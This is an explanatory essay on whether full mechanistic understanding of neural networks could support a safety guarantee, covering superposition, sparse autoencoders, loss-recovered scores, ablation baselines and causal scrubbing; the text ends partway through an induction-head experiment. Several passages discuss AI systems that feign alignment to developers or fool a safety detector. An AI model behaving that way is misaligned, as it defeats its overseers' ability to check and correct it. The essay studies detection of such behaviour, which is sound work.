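# What it would mean to fully understand a neural network, and whether that could support a safety guarantee

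## Why safety researchers wanted complete explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training process sets the constants in these operations, called weights, and the people who run that process almost never know what mechanisms it has produced, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's weights and internal values produce a behaviour, so it requires more than running the network and recording its inputs and outputs.

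Most work in the field aims at partial explanations, but some safety researchers have hoped for an explanation complete enough to rule out dangerous behaviour before anyone used the system. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to "open the black box and understand all its pieces". Judging that ambition requires a completeness standard, a rule for deciding when an explanation leaves out nothing important. Researchers have proposed several conflicting standards.

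### The basic concepts, in a network with one neuron

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a network small enough to check by hand. We can interpret each input as a text with two properties: f₁ is 1 if the text is in French, f₂ is 1 if it mentions a dog, and each is 0 otherwise. The properties occur independently, each with probability p, say 1%. Researchers call such a property a feature when they think the network represents it.

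The network has one neuron, a unit that computes an internal value, called an activation, from the input. Here the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The network then computes two outputs using ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU(h) is the French output and ReLU(−h) is the dog output. A French text without a dog gives h = 1 and outputs (1, 0), which is right. An English text about a dog gives h = −1 and outputs (0, 1), which is also right. But a French text about a dog gives h = 0 and outputs (0, 0), the same as a text with neither property.

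The loss is the number that training minimises. In this network it is the squared error summed over both outputs, which averages 2p², or 0.0002. (For a language model, it is the average surprise at the next token, a word or piece of a word, measured in nats or bits.) If the network instead used its one neuron only for French, and not for dogs, the average loss would be p, or 0.01, which is fifty times as much. Sharing the neuron gives a lower loss whenever p is below one half.

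Ablation means removing or replacing an activation to see how the behaviour changes. If a researcher fixes h at zero, both outputs stay at zero and the average loss rises to 2p, or 0.02, which confirms that the behaviour depends on h. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The French circuit consists of the weight +1, the neuron and the first output. The dog circuit uses the same neuron but has its own weight and output.

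Two features in one neuron is the smallest case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce it. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 activations and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more than five, at first in opposed pairs like the French and dog features above. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending these results to real networks, but they had reason to expect something similar. Language models can recall facts about people mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and features that rare seldom interfere with each other.

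Superposition makes a network harder to read because neurons no longer correspond to single concepts. The usual remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Mood Matters* (2026), a paper on language models' sensitivity to syntax, describes the standard method. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of coefficients. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero coefficients, but it does not guarantee that a person can interpret every learned direction. For the one-neuron network, an ideal dictionary has two entries, +1 and −1, and reconstructs h perfectly on every text. However, it lists no features for a French text about a dog, because h is zero.

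### Why more testing did not seem enough

Suppose a tester runs the one-neuron network on a thousand random texts. Only one text in ten thousand is a French text about dogs, so about nine testers in ten would see none and report that the network is flawless. Someone who reads the two weights would find in a minute that the network fails on these texts.

This would matter little for most products, because users find the fault and the maker repairs it. Two worries made it matter more for powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", because if a sufficiently capable system fails badly enough, nobody is left to learn from the failure. It also argues that evidence from weaker systems, which people can test safely, may not carry over to more capable ones, which have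 options the weaker systems never had. For example, a more capable system might change its outward behaviour to look aligned to its developers.

That example shows a limit of testing. If a trustworthy system and a deceptive one are equally likely to pass a test, passing doesn't change the odds that a system is deceptive, even after a thousand such tests. Evidence about the internal computation might still distinguish the two systems, because they would have to differ somewhere inside.

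*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* sets out and rejects this argument, which holds that a deceptive system can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but that faking its own internal processes seems much harder. Its author once found the argument convincing, but now thinks it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either, even when no system is trying to hide anything. This seems a sound objection to treating interpretability as the only dependable check. It is a weaker objection to using internal evidence alongside tests, because a mistaken explanation and a lucky run of tests have different causes. The case for using both doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's premises, only on failures being rare and very harmful.

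### Presence, absence and the list of all features

The evidence researchers need from a network's internals depends on the claim they want to make. To show that the one-neuron network detects French, they only need to find that h equals 1 on French texts without dogs and that ablating h turns off the French output. Later discoveries about h will not overturn that conclusion.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies many features that are present in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found features for unsafe code, deception, power seeking and other dangerous subjects, and showed that these features influence the model's outputs. They added that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is, since a model that can discuss deception has to represent it.

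It is harder to show that a feature is absent than that it is present. Suppose someone wants to show that h carries no information about French, and uses a linear probe, which predicts a feature by multiplying the activation by one constant and adding another. The best linear probe explains exactly half of the variance in f₁, however rare the features are. A researcher who counted a feature as present only if the probe explained more than 90% of its variance would declare f₁ absent, yet a ReLU readout of the same activation explains about 99%. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low probe score need not mean a missing feature. To support the claim that a network lacks some mechanism, an explanation has to cover everything in the network that could serve as that mechanism, in any form, because even one unexplained component leaves the question open.

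Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to get such coverage. If researchers could list every feature in a network, they would have "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", and could check a statement about all features by going down the list. The list might also expose problems that nobody had thought to test for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) credits this ambition to Elhage and colleagues and calls it enumerative safety. As the paper describes it, the aim is to list all of a model's features, use them to explain its computations in a way humans can understand, and from this guarantee that the model will not engage in behaviours such as deception.

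In the 2022 proposal, Elhage and colleagues hoped to support subtle claims, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain specified circuits. They did not expect to find that a capable model has no deception feature at all, for the reason just given. A list of features is therefore only part of what enumerative safety requires. Researchers would also need a complete account of how the features affect one another.

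In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah repeated the hope and called it "vague, highly speculative". The hope depended on solving superposition and then scaling the method to very large models. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said the field's value for safety would depend on whether superposition could be solved.

Checking a list of features works only if the whole computation breaks up into features that each mean something on their own. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, challenges that assumption. For example, a variable that counts how many times a loop has run in a computer program has an exact role, but it matches no property of the program's input or output. A person shown only the inputs on which it is large might never guess what it is. A bigger dictionary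 of features doesn't necessarily bring researchers closer to a complete explanation either. In the limit, it could hold one entry for every data point, which would cover everything without explaining any of it. If this is right, and the data-point case is hard to dispute, a complete explanation has to do more than cover everything.

### Four blanks in any claim of full understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. These are very different standards. Others can check a claim that a network is fully understood only if the person making it specifies what the explanation covers (the weights, the activations or the behaviour), which inputs it applies to, how its accuracy is measured, and how much error is acceptable.

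One explanation of the one-neuron network's behaviour is that each output copies its feature. If each feature has probability p, this explanation leaves a share p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained.

| Inputs | Measure | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature present in 1% of texts | Share of variance unexplained | 2% | Passes, at 1.01% |
| Each feature present in 1% of texts | Share of variance unexplained | 1% | Fails, at 1.01% |
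| Each feature present in 50% of texts | Share of variance unexplained | 2% | Fails, at 100% |
| All four combinations of features | Largest error in either output | Anything below 1 | Fails, on French texts about dogs |

The network and the explanation are the same in every row. If the explanation instead describes the computation, "h is f₁ − f₂, and each output is a ReLU of h or −h", it is exact on all four combinations and also predicts where the copying fails. An explanation of activations can fall between these cases. Shi and colleagues note that a network may behave the same after a researcher replaces an activation with a reconstruction, even if the reconstruction does not reproduce the original computation.

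The choice of inputs deserves the most suspicion when safety is at stake. Elhage and colleagues wanted explanations that hold over the full range of inputs and beyond it, and they doubted that explanations fitted to a narrow range would do so. Some researchers include the tolerance in the definition itself. In *Competing with sampling*, a research agenda from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an algorithm uses an explanation to estimate a network's average output. The estimate's squared error may be at most ε² times the variance of that output, and the algorithm may run for a time proportional to 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller therefore means allowing a hundred times the computation.

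### Average-case and worst-case claims

The first three rows of the table concern averages over a distribution of inputs, and the last concerns every allowed input. Olah saw this difference as the main obstacle to using machine learning's ordinary tools for safety. Machine learning usually works with expected values, but safety researchers want to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate anyone, which is a claim about the worst case.

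An average limits individual failures, but only weakly. If the average loss is L, an input that occurs with probability q can have a loss as high as L/q. In the one-neuron network, L is 0.0002 and French texts about dogs have q = 0.0001, so the limit is 2. The actual loss on those texts is also 2, because they account for all of the network's error. The limit is looser for rarer inputs, and an input's rarity in testing doesn't protect against failure if a user looks for that input or the system is deployed where such inputs are common.

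A better readout would not help, as a second example from Shi and colleagues shows. It has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The network recovers any single active feature exactly. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from the one in which all three are absent.

A guarantee before deployment is a justified statement made before anyone uses the model. It can be an average-case claim that a specified harm will occur below a very low stated rate, rather than a worst-case claim. Checking such a claim by sampling takes many runs, since an event with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million runs.

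### Understanding by a person and by an algorithm

Enumerative safety, as the researchers who first used the term described it, requires an explanation that people can understand. Olah also preferred that humans do the analysis, if that is possible. He compared automated interpretability to the four-colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way no human can follow. He admitted that part of his reluctance was aesthetic. His more serious concern was that people who rely on one AI system to audit another have to trust the auditor.

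ARC instead aims for what it calls "full, algorithmic understanding," which it contrasts with the partial, human understanding that most of the field pursues. Its researchers expect the structures inside neural networks to be too complicated for humans to fully understand, so they imagine an explanation written in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would take this explanation as input and calculate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic output.

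Producing explanations that people can read and producing explanations that an algorithm can use are different goals, and progress on one may not be progress on the other. A person reading an explanation may notice a danger that nobody had defined in advance. But people can only take in so much. Large language models contain millions of neurons and probably many more features, and one trained network with only 432 parameters still has no full explanation. The length of explanation an algorithm can work through is limited only by computing power, but someone must first specify what it should calculate. In ARC's scheme, that specification is a detector, a second program that labels outputs as catastrophic or harmless. ARC acknowledges that a system smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

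## Measuring an explanation by how much of the model's loss it recovers

Researchers most commonly measure an explanation's accuracy by using it to replace part of the network. They first run the model on ordinary text and record its average loss. They then replace one part of the model, such as the activations at one layer, with the explanation's predictions for that part and run the same text again, leaving everything else unchanged. If the explanation captures what matters, the loss should hardly rise.

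A rise of 0.1 nats means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the rise they would get from no explanation at all. They choose a baseline, usually the loss after they wipe out the same part of the model, and compute

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − model loss)

An explanation scores 1, or 100%, if it works as well as the original part, and 0 if it works no better than removing the part.

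A wrong explanation can score above 100%, as the one-neuron network shows. The network's loss is 0.0002, and fixing h at zero raises it to 0.02. The explanation that each output copies its feature is wrong about French texts that mention dogs. But if a researcher replaces the outputs with copies of the features, the loss falls to zero, because training aimed for perfect copying. The explanation scores 0.02/0.0198, or 101%, because it omits the network's only fault.

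The researchers who developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations it treats as interchangeable, use this formula to help compare losses. They warn that the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and they call it "not very meaningful as a fraction".

A researcher could instead compare the altered model's outputs with the original's on each input, which would expose the copying explanation. The causal scrubbing researchers prefer average loss because some of a model's behaviour may be noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would have to explain the noise too. Even a network with random weights would then need a long explanation, although it does nothing interesting. This reason is fair if the aim is to learn how a model succeeds, but average loss seems like the wrong measure for safety researchers, who care at least as much about how a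 model fails.

### What each baseline assumes

Zero ablation, the simplest baseline, sets the chosen activations to zero, on the assumption that zero carries no information. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may rely on an activation's usual level as a constant, so removing it can disrupt computation unrelated to the behaviour under study. They found zero ablation gave noisy results.

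Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same. The choice of reference set therefore determines what information the explanation does not have to account for. For example, if every reference text ends just before a person's name, the information that a name comes next survives the ablation.

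Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from another input, so the network at least receives a value that it really produces. An average of many activations may be a value that never occurs, and later layers can respond to it unpredictably. The causal scrubbing paper favours resampling for this reason and gives an example in which the other methods mislead. In a model with three modules, the third takes over whenever the second outputs zero. Setting the second module's output to zero therefore changes performance very little, and a researcher would conclude that the module doesn't matter. Replacing its output with the one from a different input lowers performance, because the third module never takes over.

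Another baseline leaves the model unchanged and shuffles the labels, so that each output is scored against the right answer for some other input. The resulting loss is higher than the loss from guessing sensibly without seeing the input, because the model's outputs are now confident and wrong. The causal scrubbing researchers chose this baseline for their percentages because they wanted to explain why a model makes its guesses, and the least informative explanation is that its inputs and outputs are unrelated.

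In the one-neuron network, h averages zero, so zero and mean ablation both give a loss of 0.02. Resampling gives about 0.039, nearly twice as much, because the substituted outputs come from a different text. A higher baseline loss raises the score of any explanation that does worse than the model.

### From a percentage to lost training compute

Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.00 nats per token, and the loss is 3.16 when an explanation replaces part of it. (The numbers are invented.)

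| Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nats | 7.84 / 8 | 98% |
| 7 nats | 3.84 / 4 | 96% |
| 5 nats | 1.84 / 2 | 92% |

A model that guessed evenly among about 60,000 tokens would have a loss of 11 nats, and one that guessed evenly among about 150 would have a loss of 5 nats. The explanation is equally good in every row, so readers learn very little from "98%" unless they also know the baseline.

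The 0.16-nat gap is easier to judge when converted into training compute, because language models improve predictably as training compute increases. The explanation multiplies the loss by 3.16/3.00, or 1.053. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, the equivalent change in compute is 1.053 raised to the power 1/0.05, or a factor of about 2.8. The altered model therefore performs like one trained with nearly two-thirds less compute. This estimate depends on the assumed exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, the factor would be only 1.7.

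Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made this conversion for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a zero-ablation baseline, but the altered GPT-4 had only the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For the baseline, they zeroed the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. This does so much damage that even a very poor explanation scores well by comparison.

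Even the 10% figure covers less than it seems to, because the autoencoder replaced the activations at only one point, about five-sixths of the way through the network, and the rest of GPT-4 ran as usual. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which Gao and colleagues say may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

The score also doesn't require that anyone understand the features. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, Gao and colleagues automatically generated a short token pattern as an explanation for every feature. They then replaced each feature's real value with the value its explanation predicted. At best, the resulting model predicted text better than a model that uses only the previous token. The explanations still left out most of what the autoencoder had reconstructed. The method can capture only very simple patterns, so better explanations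 would presumably recover more of the loss. Most published percentages measure only how much loss the features recover, not how much explanations of those features recover.

### Scoring a circuit on one task

Researchers who study circuits usually apply the same idea to one narrow behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked at how GPT-2 small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Over 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

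Their explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to keep the final heads from attending to John, so the final heads copy the other name to the output. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

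Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no components that the model doesn't use. On faithfulness, their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a figure that later researchers re-examined. The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but Wang and colleagues report that it failed the hardest tests.

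Their findings show why they wanted more than faithfulness. Some "backup" heads copy the name only when a researcher knocks out the heads that normally do it. A circuit could omit these backup heads and still be perfectly faithful on ordinary sentences, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of knocking out the main heads would be wrong. Other heads push against the right answer. Omitting those would probably raise the logit difference, so a less complete circuit could score higher.

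The 87% score also leaves out a large part of the network. Wang and colleagues kept the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, intact when they tested the circuit. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Their score therefore measures how well 26 attention heads account for the work of all the heads while the MLPs keep running.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from autoencoder features instead of heads. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used the loss-recovered formula, but measured task performance instead of loss and used mean ablation as the baseline. About 100 features and other nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small research model, and about 500 accounted for most of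 the performance of the larger Gemma-2-2B. When they used neurons instead, they needed roughly 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half.

Marks and colleagues measured completeness by removing the circuit and scoring what was left, which should be close to zero. Removing only a few nodes destroyed performance. These are good results for a narrow task, but the scoring left out the first third of the network, because early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. The circuits also included nodes for the autoencoders' errors, which nobody can interpret, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream badly damaged the model.

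Marks and colleagues accepted a much lower score to get circuits small enough for a person to label every node. The annotated circuits had 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and each scored 0.21. That is enough to show a plausible mechanism but falls far short of a complete explanation, even for a task a child can do.

### How the score moves when the test changes

The 87% for indirect object identification depends on how the ablation is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what replacement value to use, and which positions in the text to change. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

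Miller and colleagues then varied the ablation method while keeping the circuit fixed. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit made of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions the circuit specified, the median score rose well above 100%. This was awkward because that test best fits the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and also when they ablated at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

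The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentages were calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

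The example also shows how a perfect average can hide two wrong predictions. Similarly, the real circuit's scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, and a few ran to tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, which a safety argument based on a circuit would need anyway.

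In some respects, one of these tests is the right one. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested by ablating connections. But Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation often changes the question. They studied a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Both circuits are correct, but for different questions about what the model has to compute.

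More recently, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* found that circuits can also fail on slightly different sentences. It took circuits from an automatic search on one version of the indirect-object task and scored them on other versions.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the connections. With a fast search method called EAP, scores ranged from −0.62 to 0.42 when circuits were tested on a new version of the task, and some circuits scored below zero even on the version used to find them. Every circuit in one comparison did better on sentences that name the subject first than on those that name the indirect object first, a pattern Miller and colleagues had seen in the hand-made circuit. These scores may reflect EAP and the 5% limit more than GPT-2 itself, but they do mean that a good score on one template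 is weak evidence of how a circuit will score on another.

### Good scores on networks that have learned nothing

A useful measure should give a worse result when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model then wrote an explanation for each sampled feature, and they tested whether the explanation could be used to identify the tokens on which the feature was active.

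In many settings, the random networks did about as well as the trained ones on this test, and the autoencoder reconstructed their activations about as accurately. In 2023, however, Samuel Marks had reported that autoencoders trained on a randomised Pythia-70M "looked bad", with most features following no obvious pattern. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for small random models, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

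This criticism doesn't apply to loss recovered, but that doesn't help much. A random network predicts text very badly whether or not anyone tampers with it, so the baseline loss and the model loss are nearly equal, and the formula divides by their difference, which is close to zero. Heap and colleagues say that the score makes sense only for the trained model. Researchers therefore can't run the usual check against a random network, and the other measures they report with loss recovered can't replace that check on their own.

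The features did differ in one respect. Those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring abstractness directly. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

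### How high the fraction would have to be

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated what score would be good enough in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt, one of the sceptics, estimated around 99% for large models, based on what he called napkin math.

Sceptics point out that, with mean ablation as the baseline, GPT-2 small already recovers most of GPT-4's loss. An explanation could therefore recover most of that loss without explaining anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 can't. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% on web text, relative to a model that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs, would bring GPT-4 down to the level of GPT-3.5. This was a rough figure that he still had to check. If it is about right, a 90% explanation may cover only abilities that raise no safety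 concerns.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called this a compelling point but doubted that explanations need anything close to 99%. He thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. He also suspected that some of the missing performance comes from clumsy ablations. For instance, one attention head may normally cancel part of another's output, so replacing either one disrupts this cancellation even if the explanation is good. The reply was that he had given no reason to blame the ablation rather than the explanation.

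Nanda asked whether it would be better to measure how much of the loss gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation recovers. In the invented example above, using a weaker model with a loss of 3.20 as the baseline would cut the score from 98% to 20%. The lower score seems less misleading. But as the sceptics pointed out, changing the baseline only rescales the measure, and someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

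Nanda's point about a few crucial places seems right, but it is more a reason not to rely on the average than a reason to lower the threshold. A 99% explanation might miss those places while an 80% explanation includes them. Nanda himself thought enumerative safety would need something like 99.9%. Another participant doubted there was any single threshold, and proposed asking how much the evidence for safety grows as the explained share rises.

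The scores they debated were much lower. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier tokens. The explanation of this head accounted for 77% of its effect on loss over ordinary text, and a more specific version accounted for 30–40%. For induction heads, which continue a sequence the way it went last time, participants guessed 10–20%. Rohin Shah, commenting on the work by Greenblatt and colleagues, said that circuit research doesn't reach 99% with reasonably sparse circuits, even on pieces of behaviour.

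Published scores for autoencoders have since passed 98%, but GPT-4's 98.2% was measured against the generous zero baseline and didn't require anyone to understand the features. No published explanation of a whole large language model, in terms a person can follow, appears to come near Greenblatt's 99%. By July 2025, when he spoke to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer expected interpretability research to reverse-engineer models fully and saw it as one useful tool among many.

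### A behaviour too rare to move the average

Suppose an explanation recovered 99.9% of the model's loss but left out one behaviour that occurs on one token in ten million. On that token, the omission raises the loss by 10 nats, so the explanation gives the actual next token a probability about 22,000 times lower than the model does. Averaged over all tokens, the omission raises the loss by only one millionth of a nat.

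With a model loss of 3 nats and a baseline of 11, leaving out the behaviour lowers the score by about 0.00001 percentage points. The 0.16-nat gap in the earlier example is 160,000 times as large as the gap this omission causes. Yet a service generating ten billion tokens a day would produce the behaviour about a thousand times a day if the behaviour occurred as often in use as in the test.

More test data is not a practical remedy. If the explanation's other errors vary by half a nat from token to token, a researcher would need about 250 billion tokens to bring the sampling error in the average down to a millionth of a nat. Even then, the researcher could not tell from the average whether the explanation had this omission or a slight inaccuracy spread over everything else. Reporting the largest error on any single token would work better, but only if the test text contained the behaviour.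 If an unusual phrase triggers the behaviour and never appears in the test text, the explanation gets the same score whether or not it covers that behaviour.

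## Testing an explanation by swapping activations

If an activation represents only whether a text is in French, a researcher can replace its value on one French text with its value on another, and the network should perform as well as before. Any explanation of a network implies that some swaps like this are harmless. In December 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned this idea into a general test. Redwood wanted the test to follow mechanically from the explanation, so that the result wouldn't depend on the judgement of whoever proposed the explanation.

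A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of two diagrams and a map between them. One diagram is the model's computational graph, which has a node for each step of the computation and an arrow wherever one step uses another's result. The other is a simpler interpretation graph, whose nodes compute things a person can name. The map pairs each node of the interpretation graph with a node of the model's graph. According to the hypothesis, unpaired model nodes are unimportant.

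The map implies only that if two inputs have the same interpreted value at a node, the model's activations at that node are interchangeable. It doesn't specify how to translate an activation into an interpreted value. Redwood acknowledges that interchangeability is a weaker claim than most researchers have in mind, and that some incorrect hypotheses will pass a test of it.

### The toy case by hand

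Redwood illustrates the method with a model that takes three numbers. Nodes A, B and C process the numbers, and node D combines their results into an output of true or false. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B represents whether the second does, and D represents whether at least one of them does (an OR). Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are unimportant. Suppose the right answer is true whenever the OR is true.

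A run starts with a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the correct output is "true". The algorithm then works backward from the output. At each node, it draws a random input from those that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

| Node | Must agree with | On whether | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (5, 6, 7) | either number exceeds 3 (yes) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | (8, 0, 4) | the first number exceeds 3 (yes) | (6, 1, 9) |
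| B | (8, 0, 4) | the second number exceeds 3 (no) | (4, 2, 5) |
| C | nothing | | (0, 3, 1) |

A should depend only on the first number, so the algorithm gives it the 6 and takes the other two numbers from another random input. For B, it keeps only the 2 and replaces the other two numbers in the same way. If the hypothesis is right, D receives "yes" from A and "no" from B and outputs true, which is the right answer for (5, 6, 7) even though no part of the model has processed that input.

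The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. If the average is close to the original model's loss, the hypothesis passes. Researchers usually report the result as "loss recovered".

An error in the hypothesis can clearly reduce the scrubbed model's accuracy. Suppose the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the model is always right, but someone wrongly claims that A checks whether the first number exceeds 5. The algorithm can then swap a 4 for a 2, since neither exceeds 5, even though A treats them differently. The scrubbed model gets 10.7% of inputs wrong, compared with none before scrubbing.

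Each run simultaneously makes every swap the hypothesis allows. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later considered whether something simpler would have been enough, but he didn't see how else to get a single number for a whole explanation.

### What a random swap shows

When Redwood says that part of a model doesn't matter, it means that later steps don't depend on which input produced the part's activations, though they may depend on those activations having their usual range of values. A researcher can test this by replacing the activations with ones from a random input, which keeps the usual range but breaks the link to the current input. A stronger claim would be that nothing uses the activations at all. Replacing them with enormous numbers would test that, but it would wreck almost any real model.

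Setting the activation to zero or to its mean changes both things, and the effect on the score can be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and one module carries no relevant information but raises the prediction when its activation is exactly at its mean, a value it never takes in normal use. Mean ablation then improves the score on data where the model's predictions are too low and lowers it where they are too high, so the change in score isn't evidence of whether the module matters.

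### Balanced parentheses

Redwood's first experiment used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It classified random strings correctly 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30, which served as the baseline.

The researchers had already worked out informally that the model reads the string from right to left and tracks how deeply the parentheses are nested. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and its depth never falls below zero. Their hypothesis was that two attention heads indicate whether the counts are equal and a third indicates whether the depth ever falls below zero. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, which rose to 93% when the researchers added that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis.

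The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific. It dropped to 88% when the hypothesis described where the counting heads get their information, and to 77% when it instead described how the depth head checks each position separately. Correcting the description of what the model averages at each position raised the second score to 84%. The hypothesis with both kinds of detail scored 72%. A single run of that version combines up to 51 inputs, 42 of them for the depth head alone.

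The depth head shows why adding detail to the explanation hurts the scrubbed model's performance so much. The head detects faults anywhere in the string, and a single fault makes the string unbalanced. When the algorithm draws every position from a different string, the head has up to 40 chances to pick up a stray sign of a fault. Small inaccuracies at each position add up, so the scrubbed model classifies too many strings as unbalanced.

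The 72% figure also makes the explanation look better than it is. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that always put the chance of balance at 26% would have a loss of about 0.57. A commenter from the project pointed out that the best full explanation therefore has a higher loss than a constant guess. The explanation does contain some information, since the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because swapping leaves the model as confident as before, even when it is wrong.

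A more detailed version of one hypothesis scored 84%, compared with 77% for the simpler original. It split the depth head's input at each position into several parts and drew each part from a different string. The researchers concluded that the gain was spurious because mixing the sources had weakened the stray signs of faults. If the parts can safely come from different strings, it should also be safe to draw them all from the same string, and doing that brings the score back to 77%.

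### Induction in a two-layer model

The second experiment tested a well-known explanation on a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. If a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", the model should continue with "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so the first "ley" is marked with "urs". At the later "urs", an induction head in the second layer attends to the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it.

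*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this on text ending in a token after which such copying tends to help. The original model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding two induction heads a different text raised the loss to 0.213, and the experiment measures how much of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis closes.

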